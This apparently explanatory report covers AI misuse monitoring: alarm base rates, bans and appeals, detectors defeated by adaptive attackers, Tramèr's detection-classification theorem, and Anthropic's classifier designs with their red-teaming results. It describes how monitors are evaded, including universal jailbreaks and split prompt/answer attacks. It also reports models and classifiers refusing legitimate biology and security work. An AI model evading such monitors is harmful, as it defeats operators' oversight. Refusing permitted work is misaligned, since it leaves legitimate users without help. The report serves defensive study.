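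Their other main objections apply less well. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at spotting something new. This counts against anomaly detectors, but many AI monitors are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text, a task that suits machine learning by their argument. They also described a "semantic gap": an analyst who learns that some traffic is unusual still doesn't know whether it is an attack. A reviewer of chatbot conversations has an easier job, because they can read the request and the answer.

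### What an operator can do about an alarm

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes a detector useless. It proposes a policy on how long to wait before responding. AI companies usually combine several responses, and a precision that is acceptable for one can be far too low for another.

Automatic blocking needs no reviewers, so an operator can use it even when precision is very low. In the worked example, the operator would block 111 harmless requests for every harmful one, but 99.9% of harmless requests would still go through. Blocking is worthwhile if letting a harmful request through is more than 111 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, which is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for a rude joke.

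A milder version sends the request to a weaker model. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users, including attackers, can see when this happens. Anthropic at first hid another of its safeguards from users, according to a company statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). It reasoned that people can probe visible safeguards, which therefore take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After the launch, Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff, made the safeguard visible and apologised.

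Escalation means passing a suspicious case on for a closer look. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how the company's filters block an answer that looks unsafe, an automated system reviews the case, and people look at it if necessary. Escalation takes time, which is a drawback if the harm happens quickly. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can recall stolen data once an AI agent has sent it out, so they credit a monitor only if it raises the alarm before the agent completes the harmful task.

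Operators can also suspend or ban an account, which calls for much stronger evidence because the user loses all access at once. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers whose products use its models, warns that the company may block an individual user's identifier over suspicious biological or chemical activity and cannot currently unblock it. After repeated violations, the developer's whole organisation can lose access.

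Published figures give only a rough idea of how often bans are wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Users appealed about 3.5% of the later bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or roughly one in nine of those appealed. For the earlier period, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites 1,700 reversals from 52,000 appeals, or about one in thirty. The success rate of appeals roughly tripled while bans increased almost eightfold. Faster enforcement may have led to more mistakes, but people who appeal are not a random sample, and the totals include bans for other reasons, such as using the service from an unsupported country.

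### Reviewers set the threshold

The base rate causes the most trouble in human review. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm can handle about 100 in a working day. Reviewing the 10,090 daily alarms in our example would therefore take about 100 people, but an independent second check would reduce the alarms to 181, which two people could review.

The operator often has to work backwards from the number of reviewers. A team of ten can handle 1,000 alarms a day, so with 10 million requests a day the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.01%. The operator sets the threshold at that rate and has to accept the catch rate at that point on the monitor's ROC curve. If traffic doubles and the team doesn't grow, the highest false-positive rate the team can handle halves, and the catch rate usually falls.

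Pramod and colleagues' benchmark compares monitors by their catch rate when they are allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless agent sessions. They reject the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with catch rate, because it depends on how many harmful cases the test set contains. The 10% limit may be fine for comparing monitors, but a service with 10 million sessions a day would get as many as a million false alarms daily.

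Who reviews the alarms also matters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives vetted security professionals access with fewer blocks, requires human review of automated flags by default. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a separate scheme for businesses, in which customers keep the data and by default do any human review themselves. A company's own staff should find it easier to recognise a colleague's legitimate work, but they cannot see whether the same pattern appears at other companies. How the alarms affect reviewers is harder to judge from outside, because Anthropic's enforcement figures cover bans and appeals but not the number of alarms or the people who handle them.

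### Who bears the cost of wrongful blocks

Wrongful blocks fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including biologists' legitimate ones. Anthropic argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

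In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, though professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model after the update. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no catch rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy rather than a more lenient threshold. A later reduction of about 60% in cybersecurity interventions came partly from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities.

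Security workers face a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to language models while defending computer systems in a US competition. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack). The models date from 2024, so the rates may be quite different today, and the study measured refusals by the models themselves rather than blocks by separate monitors.

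The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned being authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests without those statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%, although some of that drop could be chance, because the models might have answered differently on a second attempt anyway. Attackers can make the same claims, so there is some reason not to rely on them. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful uses in high-risk security work differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. A classifier that sees only the text cannot check either.

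Complaints continued in 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes reports of blocks on ordinary software development, structural biology and security teaching materials. These complaints don't show how common such blocks are. *The safety penalty*, from security vendor Cisco's research arm, Talos, warns that a block could interrupt the work of defenders who run core operations on hosted models, and advises them to track how often blocks happen.

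Developers mainly reduce wrongful blocks by verifying people outside the conversation and giving them fewer restrictions. This avoids lowering the threshold for everyone else, but it works best for established institutions. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and opens the program to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic aims to decide on cybersecurity applications within seven business days, which is too slow for someone who is first blocked while responding to an attack. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a researcher responding to a Nigerian government call for Lassa fever vaccines describes running into safeguards while using AI systems to design one. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions for vetted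 biologists, only to a set of US organisations, but said it was working to extend access abroad.

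## Why do anomaly detectors fail against attackers who know about them?

Any estimate of how many alarms are real depends on the catch rate, which an adaptive attacker tries to lower. An attacker who knows how a detector scores inputs can search for an input that makes the model err but still scores as normal. Researchers have studied this problem longest in image recognition, where they have spent about a decade building and defeating detectors for adversarial examples.

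### Ten detectors and thirteen later defences

By 2017, researchers had proposed many ways to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, but most of them did not work. Several groups instead tried to detect tampered images and reject them, which seemed easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers. They used two standard datasets: MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and frogs.

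All ten detectors failed once Carlini and Wagner targeted them. The table shows how much more an attacker had to change an image to beat both the classifier and the detector than to beat the classifier alone.

| What the detectors did | Number of detectors | Extra change needed, MNIST | Extra change needed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a network to recognise adversarial examples | 3 | 10–11% (two detectors) | 8–34% |
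| Used principal component analysis to find unusual patterns | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Compared the input statistically with normal images | 2 | 0% and 85% | 0% |
| Blurred the image, or added randomness to the network | 2 | 0% and 85% | 0% and 95% |

Half of the detectors made no difference on either the MNIST digits or the CIFAR-10 photographs. The best one, which randomly switched off parts of the network, nearly doubled the change an attacker needed on CIFAR-10. But the changes that fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier are about ten times smaller than those needed for MNIST, so doubling them still leaves an image that looks untouched. Two detectors helped noticeably on MNIST, but one of them did nothing on CIFAR-10, which is a reason to distrust results from simple images alone.

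Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. The original tests had often used weak attacks that were easy to detect, and a stronger general-purpose attack was enough to expose the problem. The other four failed both against an attacker who had a copy of the detector and against a gray-box attacker who knew its design and training method.

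Carlini and Wagner set a demanding standard for calling a detector broken. They let the defender flag up to 50% of normal images, far more than a real operator could tolerate, and still reduced the detection rate for adversarial images to 50%, no better than chance. A real attacker might settle for a much lower success rate. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial examples may not differ inherently from normal images. The detectors seem to have learned to recognise traces of particular attacks, which an attacker can avoid leaving.

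Most researchers accepted the criticism. Hardly any papers on defences included a test against an adaptive attacker in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The paper re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Some were detectors, and others were classifiers meant to label attacked images correctly. All thirteen did substantially worse than their designers had reported, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. Twelve of the design teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

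### What a fair test requires

The thirteen defences failed even though almost all of their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Such a test mostly shows that the new defence differs from the old one.

Complicated defences were not necessarily harder to beat. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and often a whole defence failed once one or two of its components did. Some designers had also combined their method with adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images with the correct labels. Many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone, although the designers had claimed that the two methods worked better together.

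Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can automate a proper adaptive test, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. An attacker with current AI tools may need much less expert time to design one. A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defence when the testers put more effort into it, so a buyer should ask how long a vendor's testers tried as well as what they knew.

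Fixed tests are still useful. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks most entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its maintainers say they cannot require adaptive evaluations because these are very time-consuming and RobustBench is a standardised benchmark. However, they accept results from adaptive tests and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Adaptive testing usually changes little for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers. For example, the accuracy of one well-known entry from 2021 fell from 66.58% to 66.56%. The drop can be much larger for models with unusual added parts. One fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and another from 18.50% to 7.40%. An anomaly detector is also an added part, so there is some reason to expect fixed tests to overstate its robustness.

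### Tramèr's theorem

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect more of these failures, even from careful designs. He proves that anyone with a good enough detector could use it to build a robust classifier, which researchers have tried to do for years with limited success.

The theorem needs a precise definition of success. Let x be a normal image with correct label y, and let d(x, x̂) be the distance between x and a changed version x̂. The attacker may choose any x̂ within a distance ε of x. For a classifier f that has to give every input a label, the robust risk is

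R_ε(f) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 1 for an image if at least one permitted change produces a wrong label. E averages over all images, so the robust risk is the share of images that an attacker can cause to be mislabelled. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this risk.

A detector g can either give a label or reject the input, which Tramèr writes as ⊥. Its robust risk with detection is

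R_ε^det(g) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{g(x) ≠ y or g(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

The detector succeeds on an image if it labels the unchanged version correctly and, for every permitted change, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Without the first requirement, a detector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Suppose a detector g makes errors on a share α of normal images and has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. The theorem states that one can then build a classifier f with an ordinary error rate of at most α and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

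1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label it gives to x′.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

This works because a detector that succeeds on an image x never gives a wrong label within ε of x. If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂, the new image is still within that distance, so its label must be correct if the detector accepts it.

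If the detector rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because the original image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x. Going from x to x′ directly cannot be longer than going by way of x̂:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and every label the detector gives within that distance is correct. The classifier therefore returns the right answer for every change of ε/2 or less. It can fail only on images where the detector fails, which are a share β of the total. On unchanged images, the classifier outputs the detector's label whenever the detector gives one, so its ordinary error rate is no higher than α.

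Tramèr also proves that, in the opposite direction, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can serve as a detector at distance ε if it rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The proof needs a point halfway between x and x̂, which always exists for ordinary measures of distance between images but not for every possible measure. The resulting detector also rejects the many normal images that lie close to the boundary between two classes. Together, the two results mean that the option to reject roughly doubles the size of the changes a defence can handle, and does no more than that if computing time is unlimited.

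### The same idea in error-correcting codes

Engineers who send data over noisy channels have long relied on a similar relationship. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Turning one into the other takes three errors, so one or two errors always leave an invalid message, which the receiver can detect. The receiver can also correct a single error by choosing the nearest valid message, so that 001 becomes 000. But if two errors turn 000 into 011, the receiver will wrongly choose 111.

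In Tramèr's theorem, the normal image corresponds to the valid message and the attacker's changes to the noise. An input that the detector rejects is like 001 in that something is clearly wrong but the label is unknown. The classifier recovers the label much as the receiver recovers the message, by searching nearby for something valid. A detector that worked at distance ε would have to keep the correctly and wrongly labelled regions far enough apart that this search could never reach a wrongly labelled input.

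### What published detectors implied

Tramèr uses CIFAR-10 to show how the theorem can test a claim. Each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 means that the attacker can change each value by at most 8. Suppose the designers of a new detector claim a robust accuracy of 90% at this limit. By the theorem, they could build a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier at the time, without extra training data, reached about 79%. The claim about the detector is therefore as doubtful as a sudden jump from 79% to 90% in classification would be.

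Even if the detector did reach 90%, it would not be practical. The definition counts false alarms together with other errors, so the detector could reject nearly 10% of normal images, far more than most operators could review.

Tramèr applied the same check to 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only false-positive and miss rates, so he added these to the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the robust risk. One CIFAR-10 detector had 5% ordinary errors, up to 19% missed attacks and up to 20% false alarms, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier at half the distance had a robust accuracy of only 10%. The team that built the detector had also tested its method on digits, with a limit on the attacker's changes so loose that an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

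Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. These are the four CIFAR-10 detectors that used the same kind of limit as the 90% example:

| Limit for the detector | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half that limit | Would the claim imply a new record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% | Yes |
| 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% | No |
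| 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% | Yes |
| 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% | Yes |

None of the twelve papers mentioned that its method would also imply a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only a fixed set of attacks, so their figures imply a breakthrough only if we read them, as Tramèr does, as claims about every possible attack. The implied advance could also be small. One detector for ImageNet photographs had a robust accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier.

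A claim that passes the check may still be false, because the theorem can only show that a claim is implausible. The detector in the 8/255 row, published by Roth and colleagues in 2019, made a claim modest enough to pass, but Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it in 2020, along with twelve other defences.

Certified defences test this relationship more cleanly because they come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can succeed, so weak attacks cannot inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had an accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, to 8/255 and 16/255, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. Detection therefore roughly doubled the size of change that could be withstood at similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

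### Where robust accuracy stands now

The usual CIFAR-10 test today allows changes of up to 8/255, so its results are not directly comparable with the 79% at 4/255. The top classifier on RobustBench labels 73.71% of attacked images correctly, up from 66.56% for the best entry from 2021. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024).

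Two papers report higher figures, but both figures call for caution. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the record as 75.28%, but that is the AutoAttack result for a modified version of the same model, and an adaptive test reduced it to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a different type of network, also under AutoAttack, but RobustBench does not list that model. When Bunzel reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026, none of its 98 models for this test was newer than 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have largely stopped submitting.

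Accuracy is considerably higher at 4/255 than at 8/255. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a smaller network that labelled 95% of unchanged images correctly, 69% at 4/255 and 47% at 8/255. The RobustBench leader labels 94% of unchanged images correctly. If its accuracy falls similarly, it would probably score in the low to mid 80s at 4/255, so a detector with 90% at 8/255 would still imply a clear advance.

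Some of the old claims imply classifiers that would set records even now. The detector with a claimed 81% at 20/255 implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255, which would beat every current result at the easier limit of 8/255. The detector with a claimed 80% at 26/255 also implies a classifier that would beat those results. It is another of the thirteen that failed in 2020.

Applying the theorem in reverse turns the RobustBench leader into a detector for changes of up to 16/255, with a robust accuracy of about 74%. That detector would be extremely slow and would reject about a fifth of unchanged images. Even without a reject option, robustness lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Bunzel notes that the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

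More computing power is unlikely to solve this problem soon. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% as models and datasets grow, and that reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, even with unlimited training images. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. A detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that outperforms people, at least when judged by the original labels.

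### What the theorem leaves open

The largest gap is computing time. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier has to search all the permitted changes for one that the detector accepts. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 4/255 allows each to take up to nine values, so the number of candidates has more than 2,900 digits. Nobody could run this classifier, except perhaps approximately. A fast detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does.

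Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope. The classifier uses the same training data as the detector, and the evidence he cites suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarially trained classifiers can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images but do far worse on new ones. He adds that many of the detectors were simple statistical tests on a network's features, and similarly simple methods had not produced robust classifiers. This is an argument from experience, and he acknowledges that the question is unsettled. For some artificial problems, researchers have proved that robust classifiers exist but take too long to compute, and the theorem does not rule out fast detectors for those problems.

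The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes some realistic attacks, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. Researchers usually measure a sticker by the size of the single patch of the image that it covers. If one small sticker goes in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, a single patch covering both would take up nearly the whole image. The combined change is then much larger than the sum of the two separate changes, which violates the triangle inequality, so the key step in the proof fails.

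The definitions also treat each input in isolation and assume that the attacker finds the worst permitted change without having to search for it. A real attacker may need many attempts, which a monitor that keeps a record of earlier inputs might detect.

A defender who sees many inputs together may do better than the theorem suggests. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a defender who receives a batch of unlabelled inputs, some possibly attacked, before choosing a model to judge them. They combined this with the option to reject inputs, using a version of Tramèr's construction. In theory, the combination can handle changes three times as large as batch processing alone when the classes are equally far apart, although the method is not guaranteed to find a suitable model.

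Their practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the time. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because a rejected attack counts as a success for the defence. Under Tramèr's rule of thumb, the fair comparison is with an ordinary classifier at 4/255, where ordinary classifiers could already reach about 79%. However, the rule does not strictly apply to batches, and Palumbo and colleagues also used attacks designed for that setting. The method would be awkward for a chatbot, because users expect an answer before the rest of the batch arrives.

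### How far the theorem carries over to text

The theorem holds for distances between texts, such as edit distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. Edit distance counts the characters someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, but it describes attacks poorly. Deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the meaning of a request, while an attacker can rewrite a whole message without changing what it asks for. A theorem about small edits therefore has little bearing on attackers who can make large ones.

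An operator could instead measure distance between text embeddings, which are meant to reflect meaning. The theorem would then cover attackers who stay within some radius of a harmful request. But the operator would need a radius that includes most rewordings of the request but excludes harmless questions on the same subject. Ganguly and colleagues' embedding-based detector could hardly separate harmful from harmless prompts in XSTest, which suggests that no such radius may exist for difficult cases.

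The option to reject inputs also helps chatbots less than it helps image classifiers. A detector can refuse a suspicious photograph without working out whether it shows a cat or a dog, but a chatbot's monitor has to classify a request as harmful or harmless to decide whether to reject it. Rejecting every doubtful request would avoid this problem only by blocking many legitimate users.

Results about classifiers may not apply to text generation, because a prompt can have many acceptable answers. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider an attacker whose computing power is proportional to the square of the defender's resources. They prove that, with this advantage, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools a whole class of defenders. This result can fail for generative tasks when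 the attacker's advantage is smaller.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that filters outside a language model cannot guarantee its safety without access to its internal workings. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, both prompt filters and output filters can face computational barriers. This complements Tramèr's theorem, which does not consider the amount of computation required. The result limits what filters can guarantee, but operators cannot use it to predict how often a particular filter will fail.

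The results for text resemble those for images more closely in practice than in theory. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had defeated twelve recently published defences for language models.

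## How do classifiers screen what users ask and what a model answers?

AI companies block the most dangerous requests mainly with classifiers trained to recognise particular kinds of harm. Adaptive attackers can beat these too, so the practical question is how much work that takes. Anthropic has published two papers on its Constitutional Classifiers, with results from thousands of hours of red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to find weaknesses).

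*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that each work on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert who wants to make a chemical weapon needs help with many separate steps, and needs detailed, reliable answers because they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is therefore much less dangerous than one that works on nearly all of them.

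### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. The chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to acquire restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

Anthropic turns the rules into training data in several steps:

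1. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests that cover every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in by accident.
4. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
5. An automated red-teaming model reads descriptions of known techniques and invents new attacks.

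Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text from contractors rather than from users' conversations. It then fine-tunes language models on all this material, which means training existing models further to specialise in one task.

If a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule, generate examples and retrain the classifier. But most of the harmful examples are generated by models and based on known techniques, so a novel attack may not resemble anything in the training data.

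### Stopping an answer partway

The input classifier reads the whole prompt and can block it. The output classifier has to work with a partial answer, because chatbots display an answer while they are still producing it. Holding the answer back until it is complete would delay every user, and checking it after display would be too late. The classifier therefore estimates, after each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

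Training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues include to regularise the training, and λ sets its weight.

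The simpler definition of pₜ is the classifier's score at token t. An alternative is the highest score so far, which matches how the system works in practice, since one score above the threshold ends the answer for good. Sharma and colleagues found that this running maximum performed better. However, only the highest-scoring token then affects the training, which can make learning unstable, so they suggest starting with the per-token score and shifting gradually to the maximum.

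Long answers are also harder to screen with a running maximum. An answer of 2,000 tokens gives the classifier 2,000 chances to cross the threshold by mistake. Even when the classifier correctly stops an answer, the user keeps the text that has already appeared.

The software around a classifier also has to work correctly. One attack in Anthropic's 2025 tests looked like a universal jailbreak until investigators found a bug that had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

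### Where the 0.38% figure comes from

Two results from the 2025 paper that people often quote together describe different systems. No one found a universal jailbreak in one system in more than 3,000 hours, and the classifiers in the other increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No one got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the graders required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no one got answers to more than six. But the prototype refused too many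 harmless requests to be usable.

Anthropic then trained lighter classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested them automatically. With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day on a service with 10 million daily requests. Running the model also took 23.7% more compute.

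### Reading the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with attacks that beat the older design. These attacks made a prompt or an answer look harmless to a classifier that saw only one of the two.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. It then assesses the answer in small batches of tokens as the model generates them, each time using the whole conversation as context. Cunningham and colleagues did not need a new kind of training for this, because they found that their existing input classifier already worked well when given the answers too.

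The disadvantage is that screening became 50% more expensive, because the exchange classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, was larger than the small output classifier it replaced.

### How a cascade cuts the cost

A cascade can cut costs as well as false alarms if the monitor that checks all traffic is much cheaper than the one that rechecks its alarms. If the cheap check costs C₁ per request, the costly one costs C₂, and the first passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost is

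C = C₁ + qC₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the cascade's average compute was 43% of what the second-stage classifier would need to check everything. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

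The first stage can raise many false alarms because its alarms don't block anyone. It flagged about one request in ten, while the whole system refused about one in 2,800, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. The second stage never receives anything the first stage doesn't flag, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

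With those settings, the lightweight classifier still accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it had to read everything. In the final design, Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe trained on labelled exchanges. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses internal states that the model computes anyway. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

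The production design, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, works like this. The probe watches every exchange while the model is writing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two verdicts:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a raw score that is higher when harm seems more likely. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −1. The combined score is 1.2, which still means the exchange is rated more likely harmful than not, but the system blocks it only if 1.2 is above the chosen threshold. A low classifier score does not automatically cancel a high probe score. This is sensible if the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, and their scores on attack data were indeed less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

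### How Anthropic tested four systems

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions with similar red-teaming. Participants received access to a guarded model and eight forbidden CBRN questions, and tried to find one technique that would get detailed answers to all eight. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round.

Language models graded the answers to each question using a list of key points they took from an unguarded model's answer. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer it produced earned at least half the unguarded model's score. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions. Because the systems received very different amounts of testing, the main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. Cunningham and colleagues excluded participants whose prompts the classifiers rarely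 blocked, because some of them might have been using the free access for other things.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
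| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computation. The production system uses 3.5% as much as the separate classifiers and about 2.5% as much as the single exchange classifier.

Differences in these rates are weak evidence about robustness because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence for reading prompts and answers together is stronger if we pool the three systems that do so. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on those systems, less than half the rate for the separate classifiers. There is no good evidence that the production system is harder to beat than the two-stage cascade.

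The conditions also changed between rounds. The four systems guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this had much effect on the comparison of the first two. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and gave participants sample questions with the grading lists. They found that these materials improved the submissions, so the later systems may have faced a harder test. The number of attempts is a crude measure of effort. The production system's testers made about 114 attempts an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours, so much of the testing was probably automated.

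Fully universal attacks, which got answers to all eight questions, were rarer. Testers found four against the separate classifiers, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the cascade or the production system.

According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters had missed this weakness in 569,000 attempts. The production system received less than half as much testing in the programme, so its clean record is limited evidence that it has no similar weakness.

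### What the refusal rates show

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of nearly 90%. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that, the rate fell by about a third. The production system also refuses more requests than the two-stage cascade, 5,000 in every 10 million compared with 3,600.

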